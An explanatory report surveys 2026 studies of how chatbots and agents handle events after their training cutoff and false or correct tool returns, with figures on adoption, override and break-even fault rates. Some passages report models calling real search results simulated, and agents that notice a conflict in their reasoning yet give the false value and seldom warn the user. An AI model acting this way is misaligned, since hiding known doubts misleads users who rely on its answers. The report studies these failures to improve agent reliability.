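US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, early on 3 January 2026 and flew him to New York, as The Boston Globe's *Trump Venezuela updates* (2026) reported that day. Within hours, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, a search-based chatbot, also denied it and suggested the user had seen misinformation.

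Wired called this expected behaviour for models with a training cutoff, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it used. In *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, Gary Marcus similarly argues that language models on their own have no information about events after their training data ends.

The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). When it asked ChatGPT Wired's question on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is very unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search. Searching costs money and takes time, so chatbots use automated systems to decide which questions need it. Perplexity told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which can lead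 to a cheaper answer based on old data.

The two explanations are compatible. The model answered no without a search because of its cutoff, and the user received that answer because the system didn't search. The Tow Center's account is more useful to a developer, who can't move the cutoff but can require a search. However, other differences may have affected the Tow Center's comparison. The system may have changed before 5 January, since Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after hearing from Wired and thought that OpenAI had already fixed the problem. There was also far more coverage to find by then.

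### Three different faults

These cases involve three faults, which a developer can tell apart from a log of the run.

| Fault | Case | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Not searching | ChatGPT on Maduro, in the Tow Center's account | A denial with no search before it |
| Disbelieving true evidence | Gemini 3 on the year 2025 | True evidence in the conversation and an answer that contradicts it |
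| Reasoning as if in a hypothetical | Gemini 3 Pro on the Department of War | A correct answer after reasoning that calls the results simulated |

The hypothetical framing does little harm when the agent only answers a question, although it wastes time and can add needless disclaimers. It could do more harm when the agent acts, because an agent that mistakes a real customer's order for part of a test may handle it carelessly.

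Tests from 2026 suggest that models fail to find the right evidence much more often than they disbelieve it. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC news over two weeks in February, giving the date with every question. The chatbots were right 88.1% of the time on average, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 95.6% of the time. In a smaller comparison, accuracy was 51% to 61% without search and 89% to 97% with it. Accuracy was 16 to 17 points lower on open questions than on multiple-choice ones.

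In 71.5% of the 1,497 errors, the model found nothing relevant or used a source with different details. In only 8.2% of the errors, or about 1% of all answers, did the model override retrieved evidence with its own reasoning or prior beliefs. But the questions asked for details such as a place or a number and seldom gave a model reason to doubt that an event had happened, so the test may understate how often models disbelieve shocking news.

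### Searching only when the question asks for it

The Maduro question named the event, but many requests depend on a recent event without mentioning it. In *BlindToChange*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) tested eight models on deaths and departures from office between February and June 2026. For example, the computer scientist Tony Hoare died on 5 March. The researchers asked directly whether Hoare was alive, and indirectly which veteran British computer scientists could write a foreword for a new book on programming languages. They kept an indirect question only if the model had recommended the person in all three of its answers without search. If the model then left the person out with search on, that was good evidence that it had found the news.

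At high reasoning effort, the models nearly always found a death when asked directly. With their own companies' search tools, accuracy was a median of 27.5 points lower on the indirect questions than on the direct ones at high effort, and 40.5 points lower at low effort. For departures from office, the drops were 15.0 and 18.7 points. The researchers suggest that models check office-holders more readily because offices change hands routinely.

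They then gave every model the same search tool so they could inspect the searches. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and effort level, at least three quarters of the failures on deaths involved no search or only unrelated searches. This happened even though the prompt stated the date and the model's cutoff and told the model to search before answering time-sensitive questions. A book foreword doesn't look time-sensitive, so the instruction may not have seemed to apply.

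An agent can also end a search too early. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested models on 225 facts that had changed after the models' cutoffs. In August 2026, they asked GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's lighter models, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna searched PayPal's site for Chriss's name and the job title, opened none of the 18 results and answered yes, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. Because Luna's query contained the outdated claim, it may have favoured old pages that agreed with it.

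Across seven model setups with a fixed set of search results, answers were out of date 6.4% of the time when the model opened no page and 1.3% of the time when it opened a page and cited it. The models chose whether to open a page, so easier questions may account for part of the gap. But giving the model the page also helped. Of 50 outdated claims about athletes' clubs, Gemma 4 31B endorsed 14 when it had to find the page itself and none when the page was in its prompt.

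Wrong endorsements by Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, fell only from 16 to 8 out of 49, so giving it the right page was often not enough. Walters and colleagues examined such failures by estimating how strongly each of the model's layers, the successive stages that process text, favoured the old and new clubs. In failed cases, the new club was ahead in some of the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the last ones. The prompts in this part of the study also contained a line asserting the old club, so the page conflicted with that line as well as with the model's training.

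### The year a model states and the year its grammar implies

Gemini's reasoning suggests that a model can receive the current date without fully using it. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar by measuring in two ways which year a model treats as current.

The declarative year is the year the model gives when prompted for the current year. The researchers averaged its answers to ten prompts, such as a request for a story that starts with the current year.

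The associative year comes from verb tense. The model continues the words "In 1960 there" or "In 2040 there", and the researchers compare the probability of a past verb ("was" or "were") with that of a present or future one ("is", "are" or "will"). The associative year is the first year y for which:

P(past verb | y) < P(present or future verb | y)

In 13 models that had only been pretrained, the associative year was within 0.85 years of the cutoff on average. It fell before the cutoff year in eight models and after it in one. These models therefore wrote as if the present were about when their data ended, but a model in use is probably running well after that point.

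The researchers then added the line "The current year is [target year]" to the prompt of OLMo2-1B, a small open model they had trained with such lines. They tried all 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The declarative year matched the target in 94.6% of cases, and the associative year in 1.7%.

The second figure understates how useful prompts are for realistic dates. The associative year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so it could have matched only 12 of the 351 target years, and it matched six. It was correct when the prompt gave 2029, but was only 2024 when the prompt gave 2041. An agent usually has to adjust by a year or two, not by decades. Among the other models, Qwen3.5-27B always stated the target year, and its associative year matched in 53.3% of cases. The match rate was below 40% for every other model.

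The study shows that a model can state the right year while its grammar still reflects an earlier one, so asking it for the year is a poor test of whether it will use the date. The researchers gave the models no search results and didn't ask them to judge whether a report was true, so the study doesn't show that this mismatch makes models disbelieve search results. Gemini's references to simulated news could have the same cause, but they could also come from training on artificial tests.

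### Why surprise is weak evidence of fabrication

A model whose training data ends 17 months before the present is likely to encounter true reports of events that seemed improbable. If 1,000 possible events each have a 1% chance of happening in a given year, about 14 will happen in 17 months. An agent that rejects every report of an event with a probability below 2% will reject the true reports of all 14.

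A surprising event has a low prior probability, but by Bayes' rule its probability after a search also depends on the likelihood ratio of the evidence. Suppose a model gives an event like Maduro's capture a prior probability of 0.001. If the event had happened, a search would return reports from several major news organisations with a probability of, say, 0.95. If it hadn't, a hoax or a mistake might produce the same results once in 100,000 searches. The likelihood ratio is therefore 95,000, which raises the probability of the event to 0.99. From the same prior, a single anonymous post with a ratio of 50 would raise it only to 0.05.

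Suspecting a simulated test can undo this. If the agent assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance to a simulation that would show it such reports even though the event never happened, the likelihood ratio falls to about 950 and the probability of the event to 0.49. The agent therefore needs a reason to suspect a simulation. A date after its training cutoff can't make one more likely, because real use always comes after the cutoff, while a simulation can have any date.

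Better evidence of fabrication is a feature common in fakes and rare in true reports, such as a page that contradicts itself or an organisation's denial of a statement attributed to it. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* points to SynthID, Google's tool for detecting some AI-generated images. Those photos were fake, but the capture was real, so a positive result from a detector is much stronger evidence against the photo than against the event. Convincing fake web pages are harder to detect from the page alone, so an agent needs an independent source to check them.

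Accepting every surprising observation would also be a mistake. When Suzgun and colleagues added subtle false premises to their news questions, accuracy fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. The most vulnerable model accepted the false premise 64% of the time.

### A procedure for dates

An agent can deal with the gap between its cutoff and the present as follows:

1. Read the date from a trusted clock, such as the one on the server that runs the agent.
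2. Subtract the training cutoff from it to get the gap. Without a clock, assume a gap of about 17 months.
3. List the facts that the answer depends on, including unstated ones, and sort them by how fast they change.
4. Search for any fact for which the expected loss from being out of date is greater than the cost of a search.
5. Search before denying any claim about events after the cutoff. Use a neutral query, such as "PayPal chief executive", and open the best source.
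6. If search is unavailable or finds nothing useful, give the cutoff date and say that the claim is unconfirmed.

The formula for stale returns, P = exp(−t/T), also applies to a model's own knowledge if t is the time since the training cutoff. The table assumes a gap of 17 months and uses rough guesses for T, the average time between changes.

| Fact | T | Probability that it still holds |
|---|---|---|
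| Latest version of a popular program | 3 months | Under 1% |
| Chief executive of a large company | 5 years | 75% |
| An elderly public figure is alive | 20 years | 93% |

Sorting facts by speed of change alone would put the elderly public figure last, and *BlindToChange* shows why that is risky. If recommending a dead person is 100 times as bad as running a search, the expected harm of not checking is about 7 times that of a search, so the agent should check. Phukan and colleagues likewise recommend weighing both how likely a fact is to have changed and how much the answer depends on it. They also note that this approach has limits, since an agent recommending a safari park can check that it is open and still miss a drought that has driven the animals away.

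An agent can notice that a date has passed and still act as if it hasn't. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave five models notes about an appointment, such as a medical check-up on 6 May, along with instructions to prepare for it. One or four months after the appointment, the user asked how to plan the evening. Across 346 answers from the four models that showed their reasoning, the models noted in 342 that the date had passed, yet still treated the appointment as upcoming in 120.

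How the date was presented made a large difference. When the models had to call a clock tool, 71 of 118 answers treated the appointment as upcoming, compared with 28 when the prompt gave the current date. In a similar comparison, the number fell from 73 of 123 to zero when software also stated that the appointment date had passed. Cheng and colleagues found a weaker effect when they told models how much time had elapsed, but their models still had to judge whether a fact was likely to have changed, which isn't necessary for an appointment that has passed.

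Removing this error exposed another. About 54% of the answers given after the explicit statement used words associated with completion, although the notes didn't record whether the user had attended. The count includes hedged wording, so the share of real mistakes is probably lower. A safer note would be "The appointment date has passed, and the outcome is unknown."

Current advice to developers covers parts of this procedure. Suggested instructions for Gemini 3 Flash include the model's training cutoff and a direction to use the current date in search queries. They also include "Remember it is 2025 this year", which became false on 1 January 2026, so software should fill in the date from the clock each time. Google Cloud's prompting guide for Gemini 3 warns that the model may rely on its training data when that data conflicts with the supplied context. For made-up scenarios, the guide suggests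 telling the model to rely only on the supplied context. With live search results, the same instruction would also make the model accept false information on the pages it retrieves.

### Side effects of a date in the prompt

Adding the date to a prompt can change answers that have nothing to do with time. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) ran six open models on four standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and coding. They varied the date in the prompt and fixed everything else, so repeating a run with the same date gave identical text.

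Changing the date from one plausible date to another between 2024 and 2026 switched a median of 6.6% of test items between right and wrong. Moving it by one day switched 4.3%. Model averages ranged from 2.7% for Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model to 15.9% for SmolLM3. Overall accuracy changed by a median of only 2.3 points because most gains and losses cancelled out.

This problem is different from a model being wrong about the year, because the correct answers didn't depend on the date. Changing how many questions the computer processed at once had about as much effect as moving the date by a day. An agent that handles current events still needs the date, but a developer who reruns yesterday's failed task with today's date may get a different answer even if nothing has been fixed. Zahran and colleagues recommend keeping the date constant during tests and recording it with the results.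 None of the 11 widely used evaluation tools they checked kept it constant by default.

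## Measuring how often agents accept wrong returns

Researchers measure over-trust by planting a false value in a tool return and checking whether it appears in the agent's final answer. The result is hard to interpret without controls, because the agent may never have seen the false value or may have had no better answer to give.

### Four controls

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an agent will accept a search result that falsely names Albert II as the first animal to orbit the Earth. A fair test changes only the text about the animal in the search results and keeps the question, instructions, tools and step limit the same in every run. If the researcher also changed the prompt or used a worse search engine, either could explain a difference in the answers.

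The researcher also has to confirm that the agent saw the planted value. Agents choose their own queries and may not search at all, and an answer from memory doesn't show that the agent resisted the planted value. In a 90-question test by Yang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 saw the planted value on 54 questions and accepted it on 32 of them (59%), while Grok 4.6 saw it on all 90 and accepted it on 44 (49%). Comparing only the number of accepted answers would make Claude look more resistant, even though it accepted the planted value at a higher rate when it saw it.

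A test needs some runs with correct returns, because an agent that ignores every return would get a perfect score if all the returns were false. When Yang and colleagues gave six models correct returns, the models answered 94.2% of the search questions and 99.8% of the calculations correctly. Their failures with false returns therefore don't come from an inability to use the tools.

The last control measures the no-tool fallback, the answer an agent can give when it receives no evidence from its tools. Without this control, a researcher can't tell whether an agent gave up a right answer or never had one.

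There are two ways to measure the fallback. Yang and colleagues ran each model without tools, using a slightly different prompt. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, left the agent in its usual loop and withheld the evidence from its returns. The second method changes less, because the agent reads the same prompt and can make the same calls, but it may understate what the model knows. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, answered 60 of 300 questions correctly in the loop without evidence and 73 when asked directly.

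### Planting errors in three tools

Yang and colleagues tested 14 models from the Qwen, Gemini, Gemma, GPT, DeepSeek and Muse families. Each model worked with a web search engine, a sub-agent (a second language model that does part of the job and reports back) and a Python code executor.

The search test used 418 factual questions and three kinds of false value. For a question about Germany's current chancellor, the plausible value was Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor, and the unrelated value was "11", the right answer to a different question. Invented values included made-up names, such as "Teslan Fengrave", and absurd dates, such as the year 54543.

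In the sub-agent test, the agent had to summarise three documents. It could ask for a five-sentence summary of each one but never saw the documents. Some summaries had a false main claim. For example, a summary of *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the Transformer design behind most language models, described the Transformer as using convolution instead of attention. Other summaries had a false claim added to the true ones.

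The code test used 300 calculations. The agent's program ran normally, but the researchers' software then multiplied or divided every number in the output by a fixed factor. In half of the problems, it also reversed the sign. The factor was between 1.01 and 2 for small errors and between 2.01 and 101 for large ones. With a factor of 1.25, an agent whose program correctly calculated 200 would see 250, 160, −250 or −160.

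The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the planted value reaches the final answer, among runs in which the agent saw it. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions that the model answered correctly in at least two of three attempts without a tool. This threshold removes many lucky guesses, since a model with a 20% chance of guessing an answer would pass only about 10% of the time.

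A language model graded the search answers and the summaries. People also labelled 200 of the search answers for whether the agent had adopted the planted value, and the grader's label matched the majority's in 197. In the other three, the grader missed an adoption, so the search figures may be slightly too low. Summaries were harder to grade. The grader's label matched the human label on 119 of 126, excluding 29 others where three annotators gave three different labels.

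### Adoption and override rates

The table gives averages across the 14 models.

| Tool and planted error | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Search, plausible value | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Search, invented value | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Search, unrelated value | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Sub-agent, main claim replaced | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent, false claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code, small error | 35.5% | 33.5% |
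| Code, large error | 24.5% | 22.7% |

With search, the override rate for plausible values is about 12 points below the adoption rate, so models accepted false answers somewhat less often on questions they could answer without searching. With code there is almost no gap, because the models could do 85.3% of the calculations on their own, so the two rates cover nearly the same problems. GPT-5.4-nano got 93.6% of the calculations right without the tool, yet accepted 60.2% of the small errors on problems it could solve.

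The override rate for the sub-agent is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 14.9% to 40.7%. Without help, the models gave the correct main claim for only 28.8% of the documents, so the rate is based on a small part of the test.

Agents accepted invented values, such as a made-up name in answer to a question about a person, about three times as often as unrelated ones, such as "11" in answer to the same question. This suggests that agents are better at noticing the wrong kind of answer than at noticing that a person doesn't exist.

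The sign of the result had a similar effect. For small errors in code, agents accepted 56.3% of false results with the right sign and 14.7% of those with the wrong sign. They accepted 13.0% of false sums but 57.1% of false logarithms, which are harder to estimate without a tool. GPT-OSS-120B accepted the false result in every logarithm run, including those on problems it had solved without the tool.

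Models adopted plausible search values 59.7% of the time for facts that never change and 76.6% of the time for facts that change quickly. The difference is reasonable because a model's knowledge of a fast-changing fact may be out of date. However, the override rate, which measures how often models gave up right answers, was almost the same for both kinds of fact, at 53.9% and 56.1%.

A model that resists one tool's errors may still accept another's. Muse-Glimmer-30B accepted 4.9% of the small errors in code and 67.7% of the plausible but wrong values in search. Written reasoning reduced Qwen3-235B's acceptance rate from 37.9% to 19.2% for the code errors and from 75.7% to 57.7% for the search values.

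### Stronger models and longer tasks

Most of the 14 models are small or inexpensive, so Yang and colleagues also tested four stronger models on 90 of the search questions with plausible false values.

| Model | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% |

These override rates are lower than the 56.4% average in the main test, but Claude Sonnet 5 still gave up a third of its right answers, and the other models gave up more. The sample is too small to rank the models. The 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 13.6% to 54.5%. Each model also had only one attempt without the tool, so lucky guesses are more likely to count as knowledge here.

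Agents accepted errors in longer tasks too. On MuSiQue, whose questions require two to four linked facts, three models averaged an override rate of 47.3%. On word problems with large numbers, seven models averaged 21.4%.

The highest rate came from QuALITY, a set of four-choice questions about long texts, where a false report from a sub-agent overrode 91.9% of right answers. Some of the overridden answers were probably guesses, because the models averaged only 40.3% accuracy without the report, and random guessing would get two of three attempts right on 16% of the questions. The agent also had no other account of the text to compare with the report.

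Errors from several tools can combine. In another test, six models had to use two tools to find a literary fact, match it to a number in a table and do a calculation with that number. When both tools worked, the models were right at least 98% of the time. When both returned plausible falsehoods, accuracy fell to 26.2% when the tools were a sub-agent and code, and to 19.8% when they were search and code.

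### The same falsehood from a tool and from a user

Yang and colleagues tested whether acceptance depends on where information appears to come from. They gave six models the plausible false values in three ways: as a tool return, as something the user had found, and under the heading "Context:". The table shows the adoption rates.

| Source of the false value | Tool return | User's words | Context heading |
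|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Sub-agent | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Code | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

The presentation made little difference for facts and summaries, except that acceptance rose for search results under the context heading. It made a very large difference for calculations, where models that rejected nearly every false number from a user accepted two in five when the same kind of number came from Python.

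One explanation is that models treat Python as far more reliable than people's arithmetic, which is sensible in ordinary use. The prompts may also have contributed. The tool prompt told the model to use the tool to solve the problem, while the no-tool prompt told it to solve the problem itself, so some of the 40.2% could come from the model following that instruction. A model that receives a number from a user also has no program to write, so it may be more likely to work out the answer in its own reasoning.

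A developer can't predict how an agent will treat false output from code by testing the agent with false statements in the prompt.

### Conflicts that agents notice but don't report

Most of the 14 models made more tool calls when the returns were false, and with the code tool nearly all of them did. This suggests that they sometimes detected a problem and tried again, so a failure to notice errors may not explain every false return they accepted.

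The models' reasoning gives more direct evidence. Yang and colleagues examined runs in which a model had adopted a plausible false value, and looked for statements that the return was wrong, suspicious or in conflict with something else. In the code test, Qwen3-30B mentioned a conflict in 87.9% of these runs and Qwen3-235B in 96.0%. They wrote down the correct value in 73.0% and 64.2% of these runs, respectively, but still gave the false one as their answer.

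In the search test, the two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in 49.9% and 59.3% of such runs. Two GPT models had much lower rates, between 4.1% and 14.6% across both tools, but OpenAI provides only summaries of their reasoning, which may leave out doubts. The label also covered remarks about rounding or formatting, so it overstates how often the models suspected the value itself.

Agents rarely mentioned these doubts in their final answers. Across the search and code tests, agents that adopted a planted value warned the user in 1,085 of 25,659 answers (4.2%). Muse-Glimmer-30B gave most of the warnings, and without it the rate was 1.5%.

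Better detection alone would therefore not stop agents from accepting wrong returns. An agent that has written the correct value in its reasoning already has the information it needs to reject the return, or at least to mention the disagreement.

### Testing whole tasks under noise

Another approach is to add faults to existing agent benchmarks and measure how many tasks the agent still completes. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models this way on simulated customer service, deliveries and shop visits, and on questions that require search. Its categories of noise were based on logs of real interactions. Users' requests could be vague or contradictory, and tool calls could fail or return results that were incomplete, false, misleading or padded with irrelevant detail.

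In one example, a flight reservation includes one piece of luggage. The false version of the record shows a first-class ticket with three pieces. The misleading version keeps the correct number but adds a note that passengers on similar routes "can often bring extra baggage without fees", so an agent could quote the correct number and still give the passenger bad advice.

The researchers used a language model to generate the noise. They tuned its instructions to reduce the performance of OpenAI's o3 as much as possible, then used the same instructions for every model. They required each task to remain solvable, because an agent that fails an impossible task hasn't made a mistake. They also counted a task as a success only if the agent reached the right outcome without being misled along the way, so that a lucky recovery wouldn't count.

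Noise reduced accuracy by an average of 20.8%, and tool noise did more harm than user noise. On τ²-bench, the customer service benchmark, GPT-5.2's success rate was 81% without noise, 72% with noisy users and 61% with noisy tools. In a separate test of timing, faults in the middle of a task did the most damage for most models. The researchers suggest this is because agents are more cautious at the start and have fewer choices left at the end.

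These results measure task success, so they don't show how often agents accepted wrong returns. Failed calls were the most damaging tool fault, although they are the easiest to recognise. In the retail tasks, GPT-5.2 succeeded 73.2% of the time with normal returns, 49.9% with false data and 34.8% with failed calls. An agent that recognises a failed call and gives up too early scores the same as one that believes a false record, but only the second trusted its tools too much. Because the researchers tuned the noise to be harmful, the scores also don't estimate how agents perform under ordinary faults.

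The two studies differ on whether written reasoning helps. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning models were less robust in most settings. These models often treated noise as meaningful and reasoned from it. Yang and colleagues found that the same Qwen models adopted false values less often when they reasoned before answering. Both findings could be right, since *AgentNoiseBench* measures how much of its original score a model loses, which can depend on many kinds of failure besides accepting a false value.

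### When a tool is worse than no tool

*AgentNoiseBench* has no condition without evidence, so it can't show whether an agent with a noisy tool would have done better without any evidence. Zhang and colleagues designed their study to test this. Their agent had up to eight steps to search a collection of Wikipedia pages, look up text on a page and give an answer. They varied only the returns, which were sound, absent or misleading. The misleading returns contained paragraphs from the wrong pages.

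The main test used HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one page. The score, F1, measures the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. If the correct answer is "Laika", the answer "Soviet dog Laika" contains the whole correct answer, but only a third of its words are correct, so its F1 is 0.5, or 50 on a scale of 100.

Qwen2.5-7B scored 22.3 when it answered from memory with no evidence, 44.8 with sound retrieval and 4.7 with misleading retrieval. Sound evidence therefore raised its score by 22.5 points, while misleading evidence lowered it by 17.6. Zhang and colleagues call this a value inversion, because a tool that improves the agent's answers when it works makes them worse than no evidence when it fails.

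Two further checks make it unlikely that poor retrieval or absurd evidence caused the result. A stronger search tool raised the score with sound retrieval to 54.9, but the scores with no evidence and with misleading evidence barely moved, at 22.6 and 4.8. When the misleading pages were on the topic of the question, the score was 9.5, still less than half the score with no evidence. The order was the same in a smaller test on school mathematics problems, where Qwen2.5-7B was right 83% of the time with a working calculator, 52% with no results and 14% when the results were off by about 10%.

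The tool was still useful when only the first search was misleading. Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1 in that case, fairly close to the 44.8 it scored when all returns were sound. A tool becomes worse than no tool when false evidence persists and the agent gets no sound evidence to correct it. The paper also reports that corrupting only the first search caused a large share of the total damage to this model's performance, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of 5.7 points. The two tests may have used different kinds of false evidence.

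An agent can score low here without believing a false return. GPT-4o scored 52.7 with no evidence and 2.8 with misleading retrieval, where it used an average of 7.81 of its eight steps. It probably ran out of steps on many questions while searching for evidence it never found. This is no better for the user than accepting a false return, but the remedy is to stop searching sooner and answer from memory.

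### The break-even fault rate

The three scores are enough to estimate how often a tool can fail before the agent would do better without its evidence. Let S be the score with sound returns, N the score with no evidence, M the score with misleading returns and f the share of questions on which the returns mislead. The average score with the tool is:

(1 − f) × S + f × M

The break-even fault rate is the value of f at which this equals N:

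f = (S − N) / (S − M)

For Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA:

f = (44.8 − 22.3) / (44.8 − 4.7) = 22.5 / 40.1 ≈ 0.56

If the tool misleads on fewer than 56% of questions, the agent does better on average with it than without it. The table applies the formula to the other models. In FEVER, the agent decides whether evidence supports a claim, and scores are the percentage of correct decisions.

| Test and model | Sound | None | Misleading | Break-even |
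|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 93% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 11.4 | 0.3 | 73% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 56% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 21% |
| FEVER, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 | 39% |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 23% |

GPT-4o has the highest scores on HotpotQA with and without evidence, but it also has the lowest break-even rate. It can answer many of the questions correctly without evidence, so a working tool improves its score less and a misleading one can turn more correct answers into wrong ones. As models answer more questions correctly on their own, their tools have to be more reliable to be worth using, unless the models also get better at rejecting false returns.

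*When the Tool Decides* (2026) suggests that stronger models don't always get better at rejecting wrong tool outputs. It gave agents a graph neural network, a program that classifies items partly by the links between them, and found that the agents adopted its output wholesale. Stronger models did so more completely, even though they had better alternatives of their own. In tests by Yang and colleagues, larger models generally had lower adoption rates, but not with every tool.

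The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **The returns for a question are either all sound or all misleading.** If each of three calls misled independently with a probability of 0.56, only 18% of questions would get three misleading returns. Since agents can recover when some evidence is sound, the break-even rate per call is probably higher than 56%.
- **Faults are as common on easy questions as on hard ones.** If they occur mostly on obscure questions that the model can't answer anyway, the agent has less to lose and the break-even rate rises.
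- **The agent doesn't change its habits.** An agent that learned from earlier faults to distrust the tool could do better than the formula predicts.
- **Every wrong answer costs the same.** If an agent without evidence tends to admit that it doesn't know, while a misled agent states a falsehood, the break-even rate falls.

Figures from Yang and colleagues put a rough upper limit of 35% on the break-even rate, the error rate above which the tool lowers accuracy, for a more recent group of models. Six models averaged 99.8% on calculations when Python returned correct output and about 86% without the tool. When the output contained small errors, they adopted the false value 40.2% of the time, so their accuracy was at most 59.8%. The tool adds only about 14 points when it works because these models are already good at arithmetic.

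### Whether planted errors exaggerate the problem

A critic could argue that a high adoption rate shows an agent doing its job, because developers provide tools so that agents will use their returns. The critic could also argue that false returns are much rarer in ordinary use than in a test that plants them everywhere.

The adoption rate can count reasonable choices as failures, because a model that doesn't know who runs a company should believe a plausible search result, even if it turns out to be false. The override rate partly addresses this by counting only questions for which the model already had the right answer.

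But a high override rate can be consistent with good judgement. Suppose a model gets 93% of calculations right on its own and Python's output is right 99.9% of the time. When the two disagree, Python is nearly always right, so an agent with no other information should always accept Python's answer. In a test with only false output, that agent's override rate would be 100%.

The agents in these tests often had information besides what the tool returned. They accepted 22.7% of the large errors on calculations they could do themselves, even though those results were off by more than a factor of two, and half of them had the wrong sign. The Qwen models often had the correct value in their own reasoning. An agent could reject many of these returns without becoming suspicious of ordinary ones.

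The override rate can't be used to rebut the critic's point that faults are rare, because it doesn't depend on how often they occur. If 2% of searches returned a plausible falsehood and agents adopted 68% of those, about 1.4% of answers would be false. Comparing scores with the no-evidence condition is more useful, and for rare faults the comparison supports the critic. If 2% of questions had misleading returns, Qwen2.5-7B would still score about 44.0, almost twice its score without evidence.

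However, faults can cluster in time, as in the earlier example of a bad update. A search index might return misleading results for under 1% of questions over a year, but for every question asked between a bad update and its repair. During that period, the fault rate is above every break-even rate in the table.

There is less evidence about errors that researchers didn't plant. In the *ToolGate* experiments mentioned earlier, wrong outputs from image tools made agents abandon a right answer 13.9% of the time, well below the override rates for plausible errors in search, summaries and code. But these agents could also see the image, so the lower rate could reflect the kind of task as much as the difference between natural and planted errors. The labels are also uncertain, since two rounds of automatic labelling disagreed in 35% of cases about whether the output was correct or verifiable.

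## When agents dismiss returns that are right

Tests with planted errors detect agents that trust their tools too much, but an agent can also dismiss a correct return. It may never use the result, explain it away, or keep acting on an earlier belief. These forms of over-discounting each look different in the log of a run.

### Signs in the log

Suppose an agent remembers that a museum closes on Sundays, and a search correctly returns new opening hours that include Sunday.

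| Sign | What the log shows | What justified doubt would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Result never used | The answer is "closed on Sundays", with no mention of the new hours | The answer gives both versions, or a reason for preferring one |
| Result explained away | The reasoning calls the new hours a placeholder and moves on | The reasoning names a specific flaw, such as an old date, and the agent checks it |
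| Earlier belief kept | The agent reads the new hours, then plans a Saturday visit "because of the Sunday closure" | The agent searches again before it plans the visit |

*When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model not using a correct tool result. A mathematics problem asked for the square of the smallest distance between the origin and the curve y = x²/2 − 9. The model's reasoning gave 18 and its Python program gave the correct value, 17, but the model answered 18.

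In one study, a language model audited more than 32,000 answers from open models trained to solve mathematics problems with Python. In 40% to 60% of the wrong answers, the reasoning contradicted the program's output, and the models followed their own reasoning in over half of these conflicts. For each of four models on each of four problem sets, at least 15% of the errors came from ignoring a correct output. These percentages cover only wrong answers, so they don't show how often models ignore correct outputs overall. When a model accepts a correct output, it usually gets the problem right, and that answer is excluded from the percentages.

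Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, studied agents that kept an earlier belief during simulated household tasks. One agent saw a knife, then wrote that it still needed to find one and went looking. The researchers collected 100 such cases and measured how strongly the agent leaned towards yes or no on a question about the overlooked fact. The agents leaned neither way before acting, but strongly favoured the wrong answer after acting, even before they saw the result. Seeing the result barely changed this.

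The researchers chose cases in which the agent had overlooked the result, so it isn't surprising that the wrong belief survived. It is more informative that the agent formed the belief as soon as it acted, before it had anything to observe. When the researchers added a true description of the surroundings to the history, the agents' beliefs became correct and they completed more tasks.

In the researchers' remedy, the agent writes down what it expects, compares that with the observation and updates its belief before acting. This raised success rates in every comparison, by 0.7 to 31.6 percentage points. However, the observation is already in the prompt when the agent writes its expectation, so the expectation may not be a real prediction.

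### ToolFailBench

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, July 2026) measured how often 19 models ignored what their tools returned. It has 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needs a tool, and the tool returns an invented value that contradicts a plausible guess. For example, a stock-price tool might return $247.83 when the model's training suggests about $180. The other 250 are control questions that need no tool, such as a request to explain a concept. After receiving a return, the model must answer without making another call.

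There are four labels for failures in tool use:

- **Tool-Skip:** the model needs a tool but makes no valid call.
- **Result-Ignore:** the model calls the tool, but its answer doesn't reflect the return.
- **Output-Fabrication:** the model adds invented details that the return doesn't contain.
- **Unnecessary-Tool-Use:** the model calls a tool for a control question.

A rule-based program and two language models assign the labels by majority vote.

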